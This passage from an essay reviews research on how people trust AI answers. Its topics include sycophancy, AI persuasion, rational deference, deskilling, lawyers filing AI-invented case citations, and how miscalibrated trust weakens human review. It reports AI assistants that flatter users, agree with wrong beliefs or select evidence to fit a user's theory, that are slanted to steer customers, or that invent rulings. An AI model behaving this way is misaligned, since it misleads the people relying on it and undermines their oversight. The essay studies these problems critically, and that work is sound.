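Only the contradictions were a good cue, because they all occurred in wrong answers. One participant called missing links "a red flag", but the researchers had attached sources to right and wrong answers equally often, so a missing link was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. This new cue was no better than the old ones, and without feedback people had no way to discover that.

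People may also overlook helpful cues. An AI's refusal to answer some questions could suggest that it is surer of the answers it does give, but participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* saw the definite answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more confident than those of an AI that never refused.

Users could instead learn which kinds of content are risky, such as statistics, citations or company refund policies. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content, so nobody knows how well people learn this.

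Even a good cue may stop working once developers know about it. If users begin to trust answers that admit some doubt, a company can easily train its model to admit doubt in every answer. Cues that depend on the content are more durable, because good writing can't make two contradictory statements both true or change whether a source supports a claim. But these cues take effort to check, so tone and fluency appeal to readers, who can judge them at a glance.

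### Sycophancy

Sycophantic answers change to suit the user, whereas the features discussed so far appear in much the same form whoever is asking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, observe that a chatbot is likely to agree both with someone who asks whether films are getting longer and with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. They cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 64 per cent of the time on average. The figure ranged from 47 to 95 per cent across seven families of models.

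A sycophantic assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. If it selects true examples to suit the user's theory, it gives her a biased sample of the evidence. Batista and Griffiths ask what would happen to a perfectly rational user who didn't know about the bias.

They assume that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

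When a user shares her theory with a sycophantic assistant, it draws examples from the world as it would be if the theory were true. If she takes these for independent evidence, she becomes more certain of whatever theory she suggested. An unbiased assistant would ignore her theory and draw examples from the world as it is, and with enough of them she would approach the truth.

Suppose a woman gets migraines and thinks coffee is as likely as not to cause them. If coffee causes migraines, 80 per cent of studies will report a link. If it doesn't, 40 per cent will still report one, because of chance or poor design. Each study that finds a link therefore doubles her odds that coffee is the cause (0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2), and each study that finds none divides them by three (0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 1/3).

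Coffee is in fact harmless. She tells an assistant that she suspects coffee and asks for ten studies.

| | Studies that find a link | Studies that find none | Odds that coffee is to blame | Her belief that coffee is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased assistant** | 4 | 6 | 2⁴ ÷ 3⁶ ≈ 0.02 | 2% |
| **Sycophantic assistant** | 8 | 2 | 2⁸ ÷ 3² ≈ 28 | 97% |

All ten studies can be genuine in both cases, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is to treat the sycophantic assistant's selection as a random sample. If she knew that the assistant would present eight favourable studies out of ten whether or not she was right, she would learn nothing from them and should still put the chance at 50 per cent.

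Suppose that 100 undecided people ask the same assistant. Fifty say they suspect coffee and receive the selection above. The other fifty say they think coffee is harmless and receive four studies that find a link and six that don't. The first fifty end up 97 per cent sure that coffee is to blame, and the other fifty end up 98 per cent sure that it isn't. The average belief is still about 50 per cent, so the group as a whole has learned nothing, even though nearly everyone in it now feels certain.

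Batista and Griffiths prove the general version of this result. If people propose each theory in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true, a sycophantic assistant does not change their average belief. But if everyone instead proposed the theory they thought most likely, the average would move towards that theory, which would help only if it was right.

### The rule-discovery experiment

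To test the analysis, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. A set such as 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't show that the guess is wrong. To find the error, participants have to test a set that fits only one of the rules, such as 2, 8, 14.

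The 557 participants worked with GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round they saw a set of numbers, made a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the AI chose the sets.

| How the AI chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **From a random list of even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| **To contradict the participant's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
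| **To fit the participant's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| **With no instructions about choosing** | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People whose AI had no special instructions did about as badly at finding the rule as those whose AI was set up to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those whose AI had no special instructions. Most of those who saw random sets still failed, but they became much less sure of their wrong guesses.

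Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting a guess could be due to chance. The comparison between random sets and the unmodified model was not planned, although the difference is large. In the random group, 16 per cent of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group. Participants also had no personal stake in the rule, whereas they might in a medical or political belief.

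The results also suggest that the choice of examples, more than praise, held people back. In a fifth group, the AI was told to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. About 12 per cent of that group found the rule, which is no worse than with the unmodified model. The unmodified model may not have been flattering anyone, since Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that it could have taken a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. People often look for such examples themselves, and most of Wason's original participants tested their guesses with numbers that fitted those guesses.

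### Whether people trust flattering models more

Batista and Griffiths describe two 2025 studies that suggest users like flattery, which makes them more vulnerable to it. In one, by Rathje and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In the other, by Cheng and colleagues, people discussing personal conflicts trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. These people also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

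*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) qualifies this. It compared an ordinary assistant with a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version and an "objective" version. People trusted the ordinary assistant most, rating it 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the objective version. Making the assistant more sycophantic therefore did not increase trust. People also found the objective version less respectful than the other three, so they may have trusted it less because it was blunt rather than because it disagreed with them.

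Together, the studies suggest that people penalise an assistant for being less agreeable than they expect, but don't clearly reward it for being more agreeable than they expect. Companies still have a reason to keep their assistants agreeable, because making an assistant more candid could make it less popular.

### Persuasion by AI

An assistant that agrees with people strengthens beliefs they already hold. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI that tried to change people's beliefs. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.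 Some returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

The table shows how far each group moved people's views, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
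| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers with experience raising money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75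 per cent. These are correlations between 13 group averages, so they don't prove that extra claims cause persuasion, but they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that detailed answers change beliefs more. An assured tone explained little of the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

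### Whether being persuaded shows gullibility

These results are weak evidence that people are gullible. A sensible person changes their mind after hearing several good reasons, whereas gullibility requires ignoring signs that the source is untrustworthy. Hackenburg's participants had few such signs. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and they couldn't easily check 37 claims during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

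The breadth of the effect also counts against gullibility as an explanation. The AI was reliably more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. If a few gullible people were responsible, the AI's advantage should have been concentrated among them. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0, as expected if knowledge helps people check claims.

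Participants did have one reason for caution. A persuader presents one side, so a long list of points in its favour is a selected sample, like the migraine studies. Almost any policy has 37 facts in its favour, and someone who hears them should ask how many there are against it. A participant who was moved by the number of claims alone made the same reasoning error as the woman with migraines. Most people make this error, and they can make it without overlooking a visible warning.

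Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Months after a single conversation, most people seem to hold views close to their original ones, but nobody has yet tested the effect of talking to the same persuasive assistant every day.

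Kim's experiment comes closer to testing gullibility, because anyone could see the warning in the self-contradictory answers. People who agreed that two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, when the figures in front of them showed about half, fit the definition better than people who changed their minds about a policy after a long, well-informed argument. Even so, the people who agreed about Brazil may not have bothered to do the division for a question that didn't matter to them.

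## When accepting an AI's answer unchecked is reasonable

The people who skipped the division about Brazil may have acted sensibly, because nobody can check everything. Whether a person should check an AI's answer depends on how often the AI is wrong, how good they are at finding its errors, and how much harm an error would do.

### The argument for deference

The argument for accepting an AI's answer unchecked has three premises:

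1. The AI is right more often than I am about questions like this one.
2. I can't reliably tell its wrong answers from its right ones.
3. Checking would cost me more than it would save.

If all three are true, I should accept the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance that use nearly the same factors: how accurate the AI seems, how accurate people think they themselves are, and what is at stake.

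Philosophers first made this argument about human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work, so each had to take much of it on trust. He argues that a lay person can have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

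In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that a person should believe something on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. In that case, the authority's view should replace her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. If she lets her own weak reasons count, she will sometimes overrule the expert, and as the worked example on reliance showed, she does worse as a result unless she picks those occasions well. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who sets aside all her own reasons has no way to notice that an authority has said something monstrous.

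Whether a language model has reasons for its answers in Hardwig's sense is debatable, but I don't think it matters much. A thermometer has no reasons for its readings, and people are right to believe it because there is evidence that it is reliable. Trust in an AI needs the same kind of support. A patient who defers to a doctor can point to the exams the doctor passed, a licence, and colleagues who would probably notice gross incompetence, but if she defers to an AI assistant, she often has only its general reputation and a run of past answers that she never verified.

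Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", but their measure doesn't distinguish reasonable deference from careless deference. They counted a person as surrendering whenever she consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer, which happened in 73.2 per cent of the cases where people consulted it and it was wrong. This would include someone who had thought it over and decided to defer. In their first study, even copying every answer would have worked slightly better than not using the assistant. Their more convincing worry is that users may not know when or why they have deferred, in which case they can't notice when deferring stops being reasonable.

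The first two premises are reasons not to overrule an AI on a hunch, but they aren't reasons to avoid looking the answer up. A reader who can't spot an invented statistic by its style may still find in a minute that the source doesn't contain it. The argument against checking therefore depends on the third premise.

### A rule for checking

A check is worth making when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

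Suppose a woman uses an AI to write spreadsheet formulas. Checking a formula takes her 3 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through takes her 120 minutes to repair. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of 4.8 minutes of repairs (0.05 × 0.80 × 120), so she should check. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a check saves only 0.96 minutes, so she should accept the formulas unchecked. Checking takes as much time as it saves when the error rate is just over 3 per cent.

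The better AI saves her time but makes her no safer, because errors get through in 1 per cent of all formulas with either AI. With the worse one, she checks every formula but misses a fifth of the errors, while with the better one she checks nothing. With an AI of middling quality, more errors get through than with either of these.

| AI's error rate | Average saving from a check | Should she check? | Errors that get through | Average cost per formula |
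|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 1% | 4.2 minutes |
| **3%** | 2.9 minutes | No | 3% | 3.6 minutes |
| **1%** | 1.0 minute | No | 1% | 1.2 minutes |

Switching from the first AI to the second saves her 0.6 minutes per formula, but three times as many errors get through. That is reasonable if she does all the repairs herself, though it may be worse for a colleague who relies on her spreadsheet.

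The rule assumes, for simplicity, that checking never leads someone to reject a right answer and that finding an error is as good as having the right answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants often rejected a wrong answer but replaced it with another wrong one. Checking is less valuable when either assumption fails.

Someone who follows the rule isn't acting on faith in Buchak's sense when she skips a check, because she would check if it took no time or effort. She may not be lazy either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that treats people as making the best use of limited time and attention. On that view, some overreliance results from a reasonable tradeoff.

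### Uneven accuracy and rare disasters

The rule depends on the AI's error rate, which differs from task to task. Shaw and Nave describe AI as highly accurate in structured domains but brittle in open-ended tasks. Suppose the 5 per cent in the example is an average. Four-fifths of the formulas are routine, and the AI gets 1 per cent of those wrong and 21 per cent of the unusual ones. If the woman checks everything, she gains 1.8 minutes per formula after subtracting the time spent checking. If she checks only the unusual formulas, checking takes an average of 0.6 minutes per formula and saves about 4.0, so she gains 3.4, nearly twice as much. Her trust then has what Lee and See call high functional specificity, meaning that it varies with what the AI is doing. But she has to know which formulas are unusual for the AI, and they may not be the ones that look hard to her.

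The time lost to an error is even harder to learn from experience. Suppose 99 errors in 100 lose her 20 minutes each and the other one loses her 10,020 minutes, or about four working weeks. The average is still 120 minutes, so at an error rate of 5 per cent she should still check. Over 1,000 formulas she would meet about 50 errors, with about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them would be the larger kind. In that case, even with perfect feedback and correct reasoning, she would conclude that an error loses her 20 minutes and a check saves less than one minute, and she would stop checking.

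When an error could do serious harm, even a very low error rate justifies a check. Suppose the woman who asked about a painkiller would give up a month of her waking time, about 28,800 minutes, to avoid a dangerous reaction. A ten-minute call to a pharmacist who catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors is worth making if the chance of such an error in the assistant's answer is above about 1 in 2,600. She can't know that the chance is lower than that for her question, so she should call.

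### Shared errors and slanted ones

A person who considers only their own accuracy when deciding whether to check an AI's answer overlooks what happens when everyone does the same. Suppose two doctors are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, independently of each other. A patient who sees both will get two wrong opinions in 1 case in 400. Now suppose both doctors adopt the answers of the same model, which is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Each doctor is more accurate than before, but the second opinion adds nothing to the first, so the patient gets two wrong opinions in 1 case in 50.

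Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same concern about institutions. Several hospitals or utilities may buy the same system and so share its weaknesses. This would happen even if every hospital had sensibly concluded that the system was better than its own staff. In financial markets, many trading systems could misread the same piece of news, react alike and cause a sudden crash.

The rule also assumes that errors are accidental. A retailer could train a shopping assistant to favour its own products, and the assistant might get nearly every fact right while steering customers to a more expensive kettle. Faulty training can also slant answers unintentionally, as with sycophancy. In either case, a low error rate on neutral questions is poor evidence that the system is reliable on the questions where it is slanted. Users can seldom tell a mistake from a deception by reading the answer. Hardwig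 argued in a later article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that relying on human experts means relying on their character as well as their competence.

### Loss of skill

The woman with the spreadsheet catches 80 per cent of errors because she knows how to write formulas. If she stops writing them, she may get worse at checking them. Suppose she comes to catch only half of the errors. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a check then saves 3 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.50 × 120), which is exactly how long it takes. If her skill declines any further, she should stop checking under the rule, and the errors that get through rise from 1 per cent of formulas to 5 per cent. Each decision was reasonable given her skill at the time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which dependence on AI weakens the ability to judge how far to trust it.

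The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Shaw and Nave cite the study as a sign that repeated deference can erode unaided performance.

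Critics noted that the centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies compared with 795 in the first, so hurried or tired doctors might explain some of the fall. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so it's hard to rule out other changes over the same months. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the system to direct their attention, which might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill. The result justifies a better study, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors less skilled.

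Some skills aren't worth preserving when a tool can do the work. Few people regret being unable to extract square roots by hand, because calculators are cheap, widely available and almost never wrong. Losing a skill matters when the tool may be unavailable, or when people need the skill to find the tool's errors. Both conditions apply to a doctor who uses an AI system to find growths, because the system may be unavailable and misses some of them.

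### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) is more about what people believe than what they can do. The paper calls it delegation if someone asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up her own mind, and belief offloading if she holds her view mainly because the AI endorsed it.

They set three conditions. In one of their examples, a woman asks an AI how to raise a problem with her partner, and the AI helps with the wording but also suggests that he has been inconsiderate. The first condition, uptake, is met if she comes to believe, at least partly because of what the AI wrote, that he doesn't respect her. The second, formation, is met if she acts on that belief, perhaps by starting an argument. The third, integration, is met if the belief lasts and keeps influencing how she treats him.

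Guingrich and colleagues claim that the effects of offloading beliefs to AI could spread well beyond one user. Beliefs are connected, so a change to a central one may alter many others. People also influence their friends, so a minority who offload beliefs could shift the views of people who don't. Because millions of people use the same few models, their opinions and ways of arguing could grow more alike. This would give the companies behind those models unusual power over what the public believes.

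The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with AI help produced less diverse ideas and more similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. That supports the claim about sameness, though ideas in an essay are not convictions. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are evidence against the claim about integration, since most of the AI's effect on people's views had disappeared within months of a single conversation. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer would make people more alike, while one that agrees with each user would drive them apart. Guingrich and colleagues think both could happen, and acknowledge that the size and direction of the effects still need to be studied.

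The problem with the definition is that its three conditions seem to describe dependence in general, which Hardwig thought nobody could avoid. A boy who learns from a teacher that smoking causes cancer, refuses cigarettes and goes on believing it for life meets all three, with the teacher in place of the AI. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames a claim, whereas human testimony passes on a belief that somebody already holds, but teachers also frame claims.

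I think it is worrying when someone keeps a belief after the reasons for it no longer hold. If a company announces that its model gave wrong advice about vaccines for six months, a user who got her views from the model can reconsider them only if she remembers where they came from.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers who file citations invented by AI have the least excuse for not checking, because citations are easy to check and lawyers have a duty to do so. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, typically cases that don't exist. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 decisions. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the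 list had 2,184 by 10 October.

Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred suspected and confirmed cases in late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one in which a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

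These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Some of the growth must also come from judges and opponents who now know what to look for.

Suppose a lawyer needs two minutes to check that a case exists, and 20 hours for explanations and repairs if an invented one reaches the court. By the checking rule, looking up citations is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 600 is invented. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports on a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. At two minutes each, he could have looked up all 60 in two hours. The court entered judgment against his client without a trial and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

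By his own account, the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The AI tools he used for review could have had the same fault he was looking for. The judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, because he either knew his citations were unreliable or consciously avoided finding out. Some of the lawyers in the database may have trusted the AI too much, but others may not have cared whether it was right, so not every entry should be treated as a case of misplaced trust.

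A purely selfish lawyer might calculate that she shouldn't check. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American entries that involved lawyers and recorded a sum of money. If only 1 invented citation in 50 came to light, the expected penalty for each would be $60, and at an error rate of 1 per cent a two-minute check would save her 60 cents on average. But her client could lose the case, her opponent has to pay someone to hunt for rulings that don't exist, and a judge may rely on them. Her professional duty requires her to consider the harm to other people. The New York judge held that even if she accepted the lawyer's whole explanation, he would have broken the rules merely by submitting cases without reading them.

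Specialist tools do not remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent even in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. The systems have changed since, but Charlotin's list for April 2026 includes errors by lawyers who used products from established legal publishers.

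The two-minute check also misses some errors. Charlotin records false quotations and misrepresented rulings as well as invented cases, and a lawyer can find a misrepresentation only by reading the ruling. If AI tools stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors will take more work to catch.

### What miscalibrated trust does to human oversight

Invented cases can get through a court even though the opposing lawyers and the judge each have a chance to catch what the first lawyer missed. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used an AI tool on a federal judge's order. The order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the legislation at issue and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. The appeal court vacated the injunction in October 2026 and gave the case to another judge. Charlotin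 lists both the prosecutor and the judge in a Georgia case from May 2026 as having relied on fabricated rulings.

Many organisations plan to use AI safely by having a person review its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. It also favours using several layers of safeguards, known as defence in depth, because no single one is dependable.

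Adding reviewers multiplies protection only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of dangerous outputs. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of those outputs (0.20³) will get past all three. If all three rely on the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same 20 per cent, in which case the second and third reviewers provide reassurance without catching anything the first missed.

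Better AI can make a reviewer less useful. Suppose a hospital's system is wrong in 1 case in 1,000 and a doctor reviews 50 of its recommendations a day. She will see an error about once every 20 working days. She is likely to become complacent, and the checking rule may even seem to justify it, since checking takes her own time while the harm from a missed error falls on a patient she may never see. A careful reviewer would approve about 999 of every 1,000 recommendations and one who had stopped reading would approve all of them, so the hospital could rely on her review for months without its records clearly showing that she had stopped reading.

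That belief itself does harm if managers remove other precautions because a person is checking. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that frictionless interfaces, and organisations that treat AI as authoritative, give staff the impression that oversight is unnecessary. They also expect some medical departments to reorganise their work around AI in ways that leave less room for oversight.

Too little trust can also lead a reviewer to add more errors than she removes. Suppose an AI is right in 99 out of 100 medical cases, and a suspicious reviewer replaces 5 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she introduces about 50 errors. Even if she corrected all 10 of the AI's errors, her patients would have been safer if she had accepted its answers unchecked.

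## What reduces misplaced trust in AI

Correcting misplaced trust requires helping people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, not just making them warier. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten, and a user accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. She then makes the correct decision on 84 answers in 100. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, she makes the correct decision on only 68, because she rejects more right answers. If another remedy lowers only her acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points, it reduces overreliance by the same amount as the warning, but she makes the correct decision on 86.

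### Confidence scores

An AI system can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones by showing how confident it is in each, as long as it is more confident when it is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 hard logic puzzles. People chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the suggestion on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

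People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels. Reversed labels raised the researchers' index of giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one from 0.14 to 0.46, and their index of refusing the AI's right answer from 0.54 to 6.29.

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated, but those labels were more informative than a real confidence score would be, even a perfectly calibrated one. On these eight puzzles, the AI's high-confidence suggestions were always right and its low-confidence ones always wrong. When a well-calibrated AI is 80 per cent confident, it is still wrong one time in five. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what a real product could achieve. The puzzles with fitting labels were also different from those with reversed labels, so some of the gap may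 come from their difficulty.

People also rated the advice as more useful when the AI sounded sure (2.48 out of 4 for high confidence, 1.87 for low). Whether the confidence label was accurate made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company that designs for user ratings therefore has a reason to make its AI sound sure.

The obvious remedy for an unreliable confidence score is to tell people it is unreliable. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. People working alone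 were right about 65 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, participants received no help in judging the scores, and only about a quarter of those with an overconfident AI noticed the problem. In the second, the researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with an overconfident AI then recognised that it was overconfident. The table shows the results for the next 30 photographs, on which participants received no feedback. Misuse and disuse are the researchers' measures of overreliance and underreliance.

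| The AI's confidence | Help | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well calibrated** | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| **Well calibrated** | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| **Too high** | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| **Too high** | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| **Too low** | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| **Too low** | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

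With the overconfident AI, help reduced misuse but increased disuse, and did not measurably improve accuracy. People could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting about ten points from each confidence score. Instead, they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

The researchers gave the statement and the feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. In the experiments by Jones and by Shaw and Nave, feedback made people more selective. Li's participants got feedback only during practice, and their AI was only slightly more accurate than they were, so they had less to learn from it. Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to make the scores accurate. That is still difficult for language models, which Ibrahim and colleagues say cannot express uncertainty reliably.

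### Making people think first

Even an accurate score doesn't help someone who ignores it. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick decisions so that people think them through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds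 for it, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with forcing. They chose the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these cases with the ordinary designs and 27 per cent with forcing, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI. But forcing made no measurable difference across all the questions, where people chose the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 57 per cent with forcing.

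The gain seems to have disappeared because people did worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with forcing. That difference could be due to chance, but a small loss matters when the AI is usually right. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy from about 66 to 63 per cent. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off among people who predicted re-arrests before seeing the AI's prediction. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does far more harm than ignoring good advice.

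People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by asking users which they preferred could easily choose one that protects them less.

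Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, only those people measurably benefited when the AI was wrong. But when choosing which ingredient to remove, people improved by similar amounts whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

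### Three interventions for language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 Americans recruited online. They presented the work at CHI 2025, a conference on human–computer interaction. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the LSAT questions right about half the time.

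One group saw the model's advice unchanged. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people adopted the advice on LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

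| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice alone** | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| **Reminder to verify** | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| **Uncertain words highlighted** | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| **Answer left implicit** | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced overreliance on the LSAT questions, but highlighting and implicit answers also seem to have made people follow correct advice less often. Whether these two help overall depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. At these rates, highlighting would help only if the AI were right in fewer than about 56 per cent of disagreements. If it were right in 90 per cent, people would choose correctly about 53 per cent of the time with highlighting and 64 per cent without. These figures are rough, because the drop in following correct advice could be due to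 chance.

The reminder did better, since people given it followed more right advice and less wrong advice. It was the only intervention that measurably improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers made 12 comparisons using this measure and one result this strong could easily have arisen by chance. For the jars, the reminder had no measurable effect on this ratio.

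A high score on this measure can also reflect caution rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad. For people who saw the jar advice alone, the same estimates gave a score of 1.07 when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, and 1.45 when they counted only near-complete adoption.

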